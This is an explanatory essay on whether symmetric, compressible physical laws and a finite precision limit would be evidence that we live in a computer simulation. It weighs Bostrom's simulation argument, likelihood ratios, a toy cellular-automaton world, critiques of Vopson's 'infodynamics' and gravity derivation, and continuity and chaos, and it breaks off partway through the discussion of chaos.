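# Would symmetric laws and a finite precision limit be evidence that we live in a simulation?

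## The simulation hypothesis and what would count as evidence for it

Some people take two features of physics as signs that we live in a computer simulation. First, the laws of nature are short and highly symmetric. The equations of electromagnetism, for example, take only a few lines to write and are the same everywhere. Second, there are hints that fine detail has a limit, so that a region of space can be in only a finite number of states. Both features would make a universe easier to compute on a finite machine, so these people suggest that perhaps someone computed ours.

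In a physics journal article, *The second law of infodynamics and its implications for the simulated universe*, Vopson (2023) gave one version of this reasoning, arguing that a universe as complex as ours would need built-in data compression if it were a simulation. He takes the symmetry of natural things to be that compression and concludes that the universe "appears to be a simulated construct". At the American Museum of Natural History's *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a computer game character who investigates his own world and finds rigid mathematical rules, and who is thereby discovering the program. In *Is this evidence for the Simulation hypothesis?*, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong relayed the argument that physics only ever needs numbers to a finite number of digits, which is "precisely what a smart programmer would have implemented".

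### The hypothesis and Bostrom's argument

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that someone in another world is computing the world we observe. The simulators are whoever does the computing, if there is anyone. People often confuse the hypothesis with the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003 and which has a weaker conclusion. As Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates it, at least one of these is true:

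- Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with mature technology and enormous computing power.
- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of their own evolutionary history.
- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Suppose civilisations like ours often reach maturity and a fair share of them simulate people like their ancestors. Each can run a great many such simulations, so simulated people with experiences like ours would vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Nobody could tell from the inside which group they were in. If 999 out of every 1,000 people with such experiences are simulated, a person with no further information should be 99.9 per cent confident of being simulated. Bostrom points out that if all these people guessed that they were unsimulated, almost all of them would be wrong.

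Bostrom's argument does not depend on symmetric laws or a finite precision limit. It uses physics only to estimate that a mature civilisation could have enough computing power to run the simulations. People in a world with asymmetric laws could make the same argument if they had reason to think sufficiently powerful computers were possible.

The simulation argument does not commit anyone to the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but tends not to put a number on it, partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the argument's three alternatives, so he thinks it sensible to give each some non-negligible probability. He notes that people often tell him it is obvious which alternative holds, but they pick different ones. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*,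 gives a looser version of the argument, in which either there are "sim blockers" (obstacles that keep simulated people rare) or we are probably simulated ourselves.

Evidence can bear on the hypothesis by changing how many simulated beings we should expect there to be. Bostrom points out that if we learned that some hazard destroys practically every advanced civilisation, extinction would become more probable and the other two alternatives in his argument, including that we are simulated, less probable. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* describes a calculation by the astronomer David Kipping that puts the odds close to even, slightly favouring the view that we are not simulated. Kipping says that if humans built a simulation containing conscious beings, we would almost certainly be simulated too.

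Unlike the argument from the number of observers, the argument from symmetry and finite detail relies on a signature, an observable feature that is more likely if the world is simulated than if it is not. The two can be combined, since the number of observers may give a starting probability that we are simulated, and finding a signature may then raise it.

### Computable, a computation, computed by someone

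Much of the talk about a "computational universe" slides between three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the world is computable, meaning that a program could reproduce it, whether or not anyone has written one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes exact from approximate simulation. One digital machine can simulate another exactly, step for step, while a weather model only computes an approximate description of the weather. Many things are computable in the approximate sense, and an accurate storm forecast is no reason to think that the storm is a program. Exact computability is a bold claim, because most physical theories let quantities take any real number as a value, and most real numbers have digits that no program can generate.

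A stronger claim is that the world *is* a computation, with particles, fields and everything else consisting of something like bits that change state by rule. This view, held by Konrad Zuse, Edward Fredkin and others, is called digital physics. Chalmers (2003) calls it the Computational Hypothesis in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. In *Pancomputationalism*, Müller (2008) distinguishes it from the weaker claim that we can describe the world as a computer.

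Only the strongest claim, that someone computes the world, is the simulation hypothesis. It requires that beings outside our space and time made the world, which Chalmers calls the Creation Hypothesis, and that they made it as a computer simulation.

At the American Museum of Natural History debate, Zohreh Davoudi, a nuclear physicist, described a proposal she and two colleagues had made to search cosmic rays for traces of a grid beneath space. Chalmers liked the proposal but thought that a positive result would support only the "much weaker hypothesis that the universe is some form of discrete computation". Such a result would not show whether anyone had started the computation.

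*Evidence For Simulation*, another LessWrong post, argues that a world whose physics no program could reproduce might still be simulated, because the simulators' own physics might give them access to the same uncomputable processes. It therefore counts the apparent computability of our laws as weak evidence at most. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he believes physics is computable, but that this is not the main point about the simulation hypothesis.

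### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

What does it take for an observation to support a hypothesis? A friend brings a cake to dinner. The host thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she baked it; otherwise she bought it. The cake leans to one side. Say that 40 per cent of her own cakes lean and 5 per cent of the bakery's do. Leaning is then eight times as likely if she baked the cake, and that number, 8, is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule for using it is

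odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds that the host baked it started at 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 8 gives 8 to 4, so the chance is now two in three.

The cake is also sweet. If the friend baked it, she made it sweet on purpose. But bakeries sell sweet cakes too, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds that she baked it stay about the same. Simulators may likewise want a feature badly and go to some trouble to build it in, but the feature is evidence of them only if it would be less likely without them.

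In the debate, James Gates described finding error-correcting codes, which computers use to detect and repair damaged data, in equations he was studying for other reasons. To many listeners, this suggested a programmer. Lisa Randall, a particle physicist, answered that any universe, simulated or not, needs some such mechanism, because one in which mistakes spread unchecked would not survive. Gates agreed. He added that scientists also discuss such codes in genetics, where nobody infers a programmer, and that he did not believe in the simulation himself. If Randall is right, error correction is about equally likely in a simulated and an unsimulated universe, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though it resembles engineering.

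If an observation would make a hypothesis more likely, its absence must also make the hypothesis less likely. Had the cake stood straight, the host's estimate would have dropped from 20 per cent to about 14. *Is this evidence for the Simulation hypothesis?* treats the continuity of physical laws as a sign of simulation. A commenter objected that they had heard others treat discreteness as a sign of it, and that the two "can't both be evidence for the same thing". The objection is right if every world is either continuous or discrete. It is less clearly right if there is a third kind of world, with laws that jump so wildly that no finite number of digits would be enough to predict anything, because then continuity and discreteness might both be more likely in a simulation than outside one.

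The ratio also shows that Chalmers went a little too far when he called Davoudi's kind of evidence "completely neutral" on whether there is a simulator. Suppose that every simulated world is a computation, and that someone gives 10 per cent to a simulated world, 30 per cent to a computation without a simulator, and 60 per cent to a world that is not a computation. If this person learns for certain that the world is a computation, the 60 per cent is eliminated and the probability of a simulation rises from 10 per cent to 10/40, or 25 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 3. Chalmers is right, however, that the discovery does not help distinguish a computation with a simulator from one without, because the odds between them remain 1 to 3.

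### Symmetry, shortness, cost and precision

A symmetry of a law is a change that leaves the law the same. A ball dropped in a laboratory falls by the same rule if the equipment is moved fifty metres down the corridor, if the experiment is repeated a year later, or if the whole apparatus is rotated together with the Earth. The laws are also the same for every observer moving at a constant velocity. This symmetry and the one under rotation together make up Lorentz invariance, the symmetry of special relativity. Objects that obey symmetric laws need not be symmetric themselves. Gravity favours no direction in space, yet many asteroids are irregularly shaped. Vopson's calculations on symmetry concern triangles and quadrilaterals, and so the symmetry of shapes rather than of laws. A symmetric law would let a programmer use one rule for every place and moment.

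The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. A million zeros are compressible because a short program ("print 0 a million times") states them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full list. The description length of a law is separate from the time and memory needed to compute what the law implies. Newton's law of gravity takes one line however many stars there are, but to apply it directly to a thousand stars, a computer must work out 499,500 pairs at every step in time, and for a million stars about 500 billion. Simulators with limited computing resources would care about the amount of computation at least as much as the description length. A commenter on *Evidence For Simulation* objected on this basis that designed laws should need little computation, while a world that simply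 exists should have the simplest laws that allow for us, however much computation they need. The commenter thought our world looks like the second kind.

A calculation has finite precision if it keeps only a limited number of digits, as a pocket calculator does with one third. A world has finite precision if the digits beyond some point make no difference to anything that happens in it. This could be because the world is discrete, meaning that space, time or other quantities come in smallest steps. Davoudi's simulations of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, are discrete because her computers cannot hold infinitely many points, so she uses a finite set of them in a finite volume. But a region may also hold only finite information, meaning finitely many distinguishable states, without any smallest step. For example, a digital recording uses a finite list of numbers to capture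 a smooth sound wave as accurately as any ear could need, though the wave itself has no steps. The best hint that our own world has finite precision is of this second kind. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, points out that anyone who accepts the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region can contain, should expect a finite number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) to describe any bounded physical system.

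### The argument in four premises

With these terms the reasoning behind the programmer's remark comes down to four premises:

1. The simulators have limited resources.
2. Simulators with limited resources would choose symmetric laws and finite precision.
3. Our world has symmetric laws and finite precision.
4. A world without simulators would be less likely to have them.

Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that the features are likely in a simulated world, which would raise the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Premise 4 keeps the denominator smaller than the numerator. Premise 3 is the observation of the features. If all four hold, the ratio is above 1 and the simulation hypothesis becomes more probable. A higher ratio means a larger increase, but whether the hypothesis ends up probable also depends on its prior probability.

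Davoudi said at the debate that her first premise is that simulators have finite computing power, "just as we do", and she asks what would follow. *Evidence For Simulation* similarly grants that the simulators' physics might support quite different computers, but looks for the traces that creatures like us would leave if they ran the simulation. One commenter there asked why simulators should be bound by rules they imposed on us, and whether the inhabitants of a simulated universe that ran on the energy of avocados would look for an avocado limit. If the simulators had no effective limits, we could still be in a simulation, but they would have no need to save computation and we should not expect to find signs that they had.

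Bostrom takes the simulation hypothesis seriously but rejects something close to the second premise. He thinks it would be "wildly computationally profligate" to lay a uniform grid over the whole observable universe. In his view, simulators would need far less computation if they computed the observers and produced plausible impressions for them, filling in detail only where somebody looks. This would be an observer-centred simulation, whereas a physics-level simulation computes the fundamental laws everywhere and everything else follows from them. The second premise fits a physics-level simulation, where the laws we discover are the laws the machine has to run. In an observer-centred simulation, the laws are part of what the simulators show us, and a tidy law may reduce the computation very little.

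Only one part of the third premise is well supported. Physicists have tested the symmetries of the known laws very thoroughly, but finite precision has not been established. Randall told the panel that whether space is discrete at very small scales is an open question. She added that no experiment gives us access to an infinite amount of information, so none could tell us directly whether an infinite amount exists.

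The programmer's remark leaves out the comparison with unsimulated worlds. That comparison requires some idea of what such worlds are generally like, and we have at most one to look at. A commenter on *Is this evidence for the Simulation hypothesis?* accepted that smooth laws might be evidence but had no idea how strong, for lack of any distribution of laws over unsimulated worlds. A commenter on *Evidence For Simulation* reversed the premise, arguing that an unsimulated world should be close to the simplest that can sustain complex life, whereas simulators would struggle to find the simplest design and might give up some simplicity to make the program easier to run. The post's writer replied that it depends on how strongly one thinks nature favours simple laws. The writer thought that nature favours them weakly and intelligent designers strongly, but conceded that "the other direction isn't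 implausible".

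## Symmetric and compressible laws as a sign of a computed world

A programmer making a large world would write one rule and have the machine apply it everywhere, because reused code is shorter, quicker to write and easier to check. The laws of physics look as if they were written this way. Light that left a distant galaxy billions of years ago shows that electrons there obeyed the same equations then as electrons in a laboratory do now. The laws are also the same in every direction, so a few pages of equations cover every place and direction.

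### A row of a million cells

A toy world can show how many bits symmetry saves. The world is a row of a million cells, each either on or off, with the ends joined so that every cell has two neighbours. At each time step, every cell's new state depends on its own current state and those of its left and right neighbours. A rule gives the new state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so it takes 8 bits, and there are 256 possible rules.

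If all the cells share one rule, the law of this world is 8 bits long and stays the same under a shift along the row. If the law must also treat left and right alike, on-on-off must get the same answer as off-on-on, and on-off-off the same answer as off-off-on. That leaves six answers to choose, so the law takes 6 bits. If instead each cell has its own rule, with no pattern to the rules, the law takes 8 million bits.

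These numbers are strong evidence for simulators if each cell in an unsimulated world draws its rule at random. The chance of a million identical draws would then be 1 in a number with about 2.4 million digits, whereas a single programmer would very likely write a single rule. But random drawing is only a guess about what unsimulated worlds are like, and scientists ordinarily expect simple laws without supposing that anybody chose them. The toy world is more useful for testing the second premise, that simulators short of resources would want symmetric laws.

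A machine that updates the row one cell at a time makes a million updates per tick whether the cells share a rule, share a left-right symmetric rule, or each have their own. The symmetry of using the same rule everywhere makes the law a million times shorter but doesn't reduce the number of updates. It does save some memory. The row itself takes a million bits, so the world needs 1,000,008 bits with a shared rule and 9 million with a separate rule for each cell. Making the shared rule left-right symmetric saves only two more bits.

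A less symmetric rule sometimes takes less computation to run. The rule "copy your left neighbour" treats left and right differently. After a thousand ticks, each cell holds what the cell a thousand places to its left held at the start, so a machine can look up the result in one step. The rule "be on if exactly one of the three cells is on" is left-right symmetric, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it when the row starts out jumbled, so the machine has to work through all thousand ticks.

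Symmetry does not guarantee a short law either. If each cell took account of 15 neighbours on either side, the rule shared by all cells would be a table of more than two billion entries. Conversely, a few lines of code could produce a patchwork by using a scrambling formula to calculate each cell's rule from its position, and inhabitants would see the law vary from place to place.

### What a uniform rule speeds up and what gets dearer

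Uniform rules do run faster on some machines. An ordinary processor handles 64 bits at a time, so a programmer can pack 64 cells into one unit of memory and update them together with a few logical operations. Updating the row of a million cells then takes 15,625 rounds per tick instead of a million. Graphics chips go much further, with thousands of small processing units carrying out the same instruction at once. This method also works for a patchwork, but the machine then has to fetch eight units of rules for every unit of cells, and fetching data is often the slowest part of a calculation.

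A machine can also save work by storing results. Influence travels one cell per tick, so the states of any 24 neighbouring cells determine the states of the middle eight cells eight ticks later. Once the machine has computed this for one pattern, it can reuse the result whenever the pattern recurs, anywhere in the row. It could not do this if the rule changed from place to place or from tick to tick. Left-right symmetry roughly halves the number of results to store, because each result also gives the result for the mirror-image pattern. Hashlife, a program for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional relative of this row, stores results for larger and larger blocks and can simulate very regular patterns for trillions of ticks. It gains little on jumbled patterns, where large blocks seldom repeat.

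That saving depends on the state of the world as well as on its law. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) makes a related argument that a computer simulating the universe would need more and more resources as the simulation went on, because thermodynamic entropy, the physical measure of disorder, keeps rising. This is plausible if the computer compresses what it stores, but a computer that keeps one bit for every cell needs the same million bits whether the row is orderly or jumbled.

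If the state is symmetric as well as the laws, a simulation needs much less computation. Under a left-right symmetric rule, a row that starts as its own mirror image stays that way, so the machine need only compute half of it. Engineers use this when they calculate the stresses in a quarter of a symmetric metal plate and copy the result to the rest. Our world has symmetric laws but a lopsided arrangement of matter, so simulators could not use this method for all of it.

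Some symmetries increase the computation a simulation needs. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, under very general conditions, each continuous symmetry of the laws comes with a quantity whose total never changes. Symmetry under shifts in time corresponds to conservation of energy, symmetry under shifts in place to conservation of momentum, and symmetry under rotations to conservation of angular momentum (the amount of spin). A computer that rounds its numbers tends to gain or lose a little of these quantities at every step. *How Simulating the Universe Could Yield Quantum Mechanics*, a blog post by Greydanus, describes the usual remedy, which is to add up the quantity over the whole simulation, calculate the error, and correct it everywhere. In a physics simulation on a single processor, this can take about half of the computation. The share grows with many processors, because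 each can calculate its own region alone, but adding up the total forces distant processors to exchange data and wait for each other at nearly every step.

Other methods need less computation. The program can track only what flows between neighbouring cells, though rounding errors then make the total drift. Or it can move the quantity in whole units, which avoids rounding errors. Greydanus suggests that this is why energy in our world comes in packets. Angular momentum is harder to conserve this way because it has a direction, and a finite list of allowed directions cannot represent all directions equally. Greydanus's solution is to have pairs of particles share one stored variable however far apart they are. He concedes that this would allow signals faster than light, which quantum mechanics forbids.

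The row of cells has the same difficulty. If each "on" cell counts as a particle, only five of the 256 rules never create or destroy one. Two of them move all the particles together, one to the left and one to the right. Two more move a particle in one fixed direction whenever the next cell is free, like cars in a lane of traffic. The fifth, under which nothing ever moves, is the only one that treats left and right alike. Worlds with more states per cell can combine motion, conservation and left-right symmetry, but they take more memory. Simulators short of resources would therefore have good reason to want the same rule at every place and time, and much less reason to want exact rotational symmetry with exactly conserved quantities.

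### Short laws and enormous states

The laws of physics would take up very little memory compared with the state of the world they govern. A megabyte is a generous allowance for the known laws and all their measured constants. A gram of water contains about 3.3 × 10²² molecules. Storing one bit for each would take about four million billion times as much memory as the laws, and one bit is far too little to record where a molecule is and how it moves. The observable universe would need vastly more. A simulator that could store the state could therefore store the laws too, and would save almost no memory by making them short.

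A complete patchwork would need a noticeable amount of storage, because its rules would take up more room than the state. But many laws between a patchwork and perfect symmetry would need almost no extra resources. The row could consist of ten stretches, each with its own rule, for 80 bits. Gravity could be slightly stronger towards one constellation, which would take a direction and one more number. The charge of the electron could shrink by a billionth each year, which would take one more line of code. Physicists have looked for small departures like these, and the symmetries of the known laws have held up. A wish to save resources would explain why simulators avoided a patchwork, but not why they also avoided every irregularity that needs few resources. To explain that, the argument has to assume that they like tidiness, but programmers who like tidy code still add special cases when they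 want a particular effect.

### The second law of infodynamics

Vopson argues that a law of nature continually compresses the information in the world, and that experiments and observations show it at work. This is a stronger claim than that our laws would be convenient to program. Vopson and Lepadatu (2022) introduced the law, which they also call the second law of infodynamics, in *Second law of information dynamics*.

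Their measure is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits per symbol in a message. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible symbols, where p is each symbol's probability. Two equally common symbols give 1 bit and four give 2 bits, while a message that repeats one symbol gives 0. Multiplying by the number of symbols in the message, and by a constant that converts bits into thermodynamic units, gives what Vopson calls the information entropy of a physical system. Vopson's law is that information entropy never rises, whereas under the second law of thermodynamics the physical entropy of an isolated system never falls.

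The first evidence came from a computer model of a magnetic film. The two physicists stored the word INFORMATION on it as 88 magnetic bits and let heat act on them. They made the magnetic grains about half the size that stable storage needs, so that the data would decay in minutes instead of years. All the bits were gone after about 50 simulated minutes. Vopson calls this result "rather trivial and fully expected", since it follows from ordinary thermodynamics. Crecraft (2024), who later tried to put the idea on firmer ground in *The Second Law of Infodynamics*, agrees that the loss is a direct consequence of heat randomising the magnets. The information entropy drops to zero because the calculation stops counting a patch as an information state once heat has scrambled it, although the film itself is no simpler than before.

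The second piece of evidence was the virus that causes COVID-19. Its genome is a string of 29,903 letters of four kinds, A, C, G and T, and an even mixture of the four would have an entropy of 2 bits per letter. Vopson and Lepadatu compared ten genomes collected over 22 months, the last of which had 49 mutations. The entropy fell from 1.9570 to 1.9563 bits per letter, a drop of about 0.04 per cent, with two small rises in between. In the 2023 paper, Vopson discloses that the data points in his graph "have been carefully selected to emphasize the linear trend", so the graph cannot show how common the trend is.

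The trend turned out to be real, however. Formentin, Chignola and Favretti (2024), in *Optimal entropic properties of SARS-CoV-2 RNA sequences*, analysed about 950,000 genomes and found that mutations had lowered the entropy of the vast majority. They link the fall to a bias that virologists already knew about. In this virus, C changes to T far more often than T changes to C, probably because of enzymes that mammals' cells use to attack viruses. T was already the most common letter, at 32 per cent, and C the least common, at under 19 per cent, so each change from C to T makes the mixture more uneven. A simple model that picks letters at random and changes them with the observed bias reproduces the pattern. The researchers could not explain why some variants come so close to the lowest entropy mathematically possible for their degree of change.

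None of this evidence requires a universal law. Favretti (2024), in *Entropic Dynamics of Mutations in SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Sequences*, points out that unbiased mutations would hit the most common letter most often, which would make the mixture more even and raise its entropy. By the same reasoning, the bias that lowers entropy in this virus would raise it in a virus that began with far more C than T. Vopson also cites an experiment in which a viral genome shrank from 4,500 letters to 218 over 74 generations. He calls this unexplained, but biologists explain that shorter strands copy faster and crowd out longer ones when the experimenter supplies everything that copying requires.

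The 2023 paper adds two arguments from physics. One concerns Hund's rule, according to which electrons in a partly filled group of equal-energy orbitals spread out with their spins parallel as far as possible. Vopson treats "spin up" and "spin down" as two symbols and finds that the arrangement Hund's rule picks always has the lowest Shannon entropy. This must be so, because the total spin is largest when the numbers of up and down electrons are most unequal, which is also when the entropy of the two symbols is smallest. The calculation therefore restates Hund's rule in terms of entropy. In helium, the two electrons settle in the lowest orbital with opposite spins, the arrangement with the highest Shannon entropy, because parallel spins would require one electron to move to a higher orbital, which takes more energy.

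Vopson's other argument is that the expanding universe exchanges heat with nothing, so its total entropy must stay constant. Physical entropy is growing, so he concludes that information entropy must be shrinking by the same amount. But a system can gain entropy without exchanging heat. For example, when a partition is removed and a gas spreads into the empty half of an insulated box, its entropy rises although no heat goes in or out. The equation Vopson uses to rule this out holds only for idealised reversible processes, so the growth in physical entropy doesn't require a matching fall in information entropy.

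### Counting the labels on a triangle

Vopson links this law to symmetry with a calculation about triangles. He labels a triangle's three sides and three angles and treats the six labels as a message. A triangle with three different sides also has three different angles, so all six symbols differ and the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. An isosceles triangle has two equal sides and two equal angles, so two of its symbols appear twice, and the entropy is 1.918 bits. An equilateral triangle has only two symbols, each appearing three times, which gives 1 bit. Vopson measures symmetry by counting mirror lines and rotation axes. These triangles have none, one and four respectively, so entropy falls as symmetry rises. He finds the same pattern in seven kinds of quadrilateral, from 3 bits for an irregular one down to 1 bit for a square, and writes that any geometric figure will give the same result.

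Pentagons do not. A pentagon can have five equal sides and five different angles, like a frame of equal rods pushed out of shape, and then it usually has no symmetry at all. Another pentagon may have a single mirror line and otherwise unequal sides and angles, like the outline of a house. By Vopson's formula, the lopsided pentagon has the lower entropy:

| Shape | Mirror lines and rotation axes | Entropy in bits per label |
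|---|---|---|
| Triangle, all sides different | 0 | 2.585 |
| Isosceles triangle | 1 | 1.918 |
| Equilateral triangle | 4 | 1 |
| Pentagon, equal sides, all angles different | 0 | 2.161 |
| Pentagon with one mirror line | 1 | 2.522 |

The score measures how often labels repeat, which often accompanies symmetry but is not the same thing. It also doesn't measure how much information it takes to specify a shape. Three side lengths determine a triangle's angles, so half of the labels are redundant. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres scores 2.585 bits, and so does an irregular triangle whose sides need a thousand digits each. Vopson's idea is partly right, because an equilateral triangle takes one length to specify and an irregular one takes three. But this can be shown without entropy, and it doesn't explain why nature would turn irregular triangles into equilateral ones.

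A material's symmetry can also change without any change in the symmetry of the laws. When a liquid freezes into a crystal, its particles settle into a regular grid. *Quantum Information Meets Quantum Matter* (2015) describes how the liquid looks the same after a shift by any distance, but the crystal only after a shift by a whole number of grid steps. The equations that govern the particles have the full symmetry in both cases.

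Freezing is also a counterexample to the idea that high symmetry means low entropy. As *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology* explains, water as a phase has complete symmetry under shifts and rotations, which ice lacks, even though a snapshot of water looks messier. Water also has the higher physical entropy because, as the University of Illinois' *Why Does Water Freeze?* (2015) explains, its molecules can tumble around in more ways than molecules lined up as ice. In small clusters of tiny balls, however, higher symmetry does go with lower entropy. In an experiment that Physics World's *physicists watch entropy in action* describes, a lopsided cluster turned up about 20 times as often as the highly symmetric octahedron, largely because a less symmetric cluster can have more distinct orientations. With clusters of 12 balls, the researchers never saw the most symmetric shape.

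Vopson could answer that his law concerns information entropy, and that physical entropy is allowed to rise. He would then need to specify which features of a pond or a snowflake count as information, as engineers did for the magnetic disks they built. Crecraft considers statistical entropy "ill defined" as the basis of a physical law, because it depends on what an observer already knows or assumes. Crecraft replaces Vopson's law with a principle about how agents gain access to usable energy, which gives no reason to expect symmetric shapes or laws.

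Two other critics, neither of whom discusses Vopson, dispute the analogy with thermodynamics on which his law rests. Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, shows mathematically that Shannon entropy is in general only part of a system's thermodynamic entropy, and that the second law of thermodynamics does not determine how a part must behave. Messages also have no general tendency to become more or less uniform with time. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, regards the formula that both fields share as a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, as ordinary as an average. The probabilities for a gas describe molecules that move through all their possible states, whereas those for a memory device describe our ignorance of a state that must stay fixed for the device to work.

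### From falling entropy to a simulated universe

Even if information entropy does fall everywhere, that fall need not be the data compression that Vopson thinks a simulated universe would require. Compression shortens a record while keeping its content. The demagnetised film that Vopson and Lepadatu modelled lost its data, and nobody could recover the word INFORMATION from it.

Vopson argues that as the universe expands, physical entropy rises by exactly as much as information entropy falls. If so, a machine that computes the whole physical state, as a physics-level simulation must, would have just as much to keep track of at the end as at the beginning. It would save something only if it could ignore the physical part, and he does not explain how it could do that and still produce the world we see.

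The symmetries of familiar objects also have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Snowflakes have six arms because of the way water molecules bond, and soap bubbles are round because surface tension shrinks their area. These causes would work the same way in a world that nobody computes.

### Gravity as data compression

Vopson has since extended the idea to gravity. *Is gravity evidence of a computational universe?* (Vopson, 2025) divides space into tiny cells, each of which registers 1 if it contains matter and 0 if it is empty. In his example, four particles sit in separate cells of a grid of 100, and the entropy is 0.242 bits per cell. If the particles merge in one cell, it falls to 0.081. He argues that the law of infodynamics therefore drives matter together, and that we experience this drive as gravity. A computer benefits because it has one object to track instead of four. He similarly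 writes that "high symmetry means less computational power", but the row of cells shows that this claim is false in general.

He then derives Newton's law of gravity in a few lines. The force is the temperature times the change in information entropy per unit of distance. For the distance, he uses a length that quantum mechanics associates with the moving particle's mass. He gets the temperature from his 2019 proposal that information has mass, which no experiment has confirmed. He sets the number of cells equal to the square of the separation divided by the square of the Planck length, a tiny distance calculated from the strength of gravity, the speed of light and Planck's constant. Everything cancels except G × M × m / R², which is Newton's formula.

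The physicist and science communicator Sabine Hossenfelder criticised Vopson's paper in a May 2025 video. By Vopson's account, she found mathematical errors, a conflict with established principles about entropy and a misunderstanding of information, and concluded that the paper "makes no sense at all". Two days later, Vopson replied in *Response to Sabine Hossenfelder’s Commentary on Vopson’s Paper* (2025) that she had offered no explicit mathematical rebuttal and no counterexample that others could reproduce. In a 2026 magazine article, *New theory of information physics could solve cosmology's gravity crisis*, he still presents gravity as a possible "computational optimization process".

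His own grid provides a counterexample of the kind he asked for. The entropy of the 100 cells depends only on how many of them contain matter. With four particles in four cells, it is 0.242 bits per cell whether the particles are at opposite corners or side by side, and it changes only when two of them enter the same cell. A tendency to lower this entropy therefore does not pull separate objects together, whereas gravity acts across millions of kilometres. The derivation gets a change in entropy at every step of the approach by subtracting one cell from the count, which nothing in the example justifies. Merging the particles does not shorten the record either, because a single 1 no longer describes a cell that holds four times the mass.

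The derivation also assumes much of what it is meant to derive. The Planck length already includes the strength of gravity, and the inverse square comes from counting cells by area. The force also points the wrong way. Vopson uses the formula with which the physicist Erik Verlinde argued in 2011 that gravity arises from entropy. In Verlinde's theory the force points towards higher entropy, but Vopson needs it to point towards lower entropy.

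Even a sound derivation would be little evidence for a simulator. The grid is an assumption of the paper, so the result cannot be evidence that space has one. Verlinde derived Newton's law of gravity from ideas about information without assuming that anyone computes the world.

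## Finite precision, continuity and finite information

Vopson simply assumed a grid, but other physicists have given reasons to suspect that detail runs out somewhere. But "a finite precision limit" can mean three things, and physics supports them to very different degrees:

- Finitely many digits are enough. A particle's position may have endless decimals, but anyone who wants to predict its later position to a given accuracy needs only some of them. The established laws work like this over short times, and over long times the matter is more complicated.
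- Quantities come in smallest steps. No experiment has found such steps in space or time.
- A region holds finite information, in the sense of finitely many distinguishable states. Quantum mechanics supports this for anything of limited size and energy. The theory of black holes extends it to every region, though nobody has tested that extension.

### What a thrifty programmer would want

*Is this evidence for the Simulation hypothesis?* relays an argument about a programmer who computes detail only on demand, with rough outlines for someone who glances at a thing and finer detail for someone who puts it under a microscope. A physical system starts in state x and evolves into state y = f(x), which an observer measures to within some accuracy ε. The programmer does not want to compute x to endless decimals for a rough reading of y, so for any ε, it should be enough to know x to within some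 margin δ.

Suppose y is the square of x, and x is about 3. To display y to within 0.06, the programmer needs to know x only to within about 0.01. Now suppose y is 0 whenever x is below 3, and 1 otherwise. A programmer who has stored x as 3.000, correct to within 0.001, cannot tell which value of y to display. Storing more digits settles most cases, but with any finite number of digits, some values of x will be too close to 3 to determine y.

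The programmer wants there to be, for every ε, a δ such that any starting value within δ of x leads to a result within ε of f(x). This is the definition of a continuous function, and our fundamental equations describe continuous change. According to this argument, nature therefore looks designed for simulation on demand. The programmer would also have a reason to use real numbers, since the inhabitants could keep magnifying forever and the programmer would never have to supply more than finitely many digits.

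Physical quantities are usually differentiable as well, which means that a small enough stretch of the graph of f is almost a straight line. The error in y is then roughly the error in x times the slope of that line, so at this scale each further digit of y requires one further digit of x. Without differentiability it can require more. For example, the square root is continuous but has no finite slope at 0. Near 0, y is correct to within 0.001 only if x is correct to within 0.000001, and each further digit of y requires two more digits of x. A steep slope adds to the total only once, contrary to a commenter's objection that one more digit of y might need any number of digits of x, depending on the slope. With a slope of 1,000, the programmer needs three extra digits of x at the outset, and after that one more for each further digit of y.

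### What chaos does to the digits

The slope matters much more when a law acts again and again. Take the rule that turns x into 4x(1 − x), where x lies between 0 and 1. It is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting points grow until the two histories have nothing in common. Two runs that start one thousandth apart go like this:

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Difference |
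|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

Each step multiplies a small difference by the slope of the rule, which is 0 in the middle of the interval and 4 at its ends. On average the difference doubles. After eight steps it is 271 times its starting size, close to 2⁸ = 256.

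Ordinary computers store a number to 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. An error in the last binary digit, about 2⁻⁵³, grows to about 2⁻³, or one eighth, after 50 doublings. That leaves almost no correct digits in a quantity between 0 and 1. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at about 3.3 reliable steps per decimal digit, or 53 steps for such a computer. It also proves that a formula for calculating step n directly fails just as soon, because the formula multiplies a rounded number by 2ⁿ.

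The law is continuous even though it is chaotic. *The physical Church thesis and the sensitivity to initial conditions* (Dowek, 2023) discusses a closely related rule that exactly doubles small distances at each step. To know the position after n steps to within 0.001, we must know the starting position to within 0.001/2ⁿ. Such a margin exists for every n, so the programmer's condition holds. But the starting position must be correct to about 33 decimal places for 100 steps, and to about 304 for 1,000 steps.

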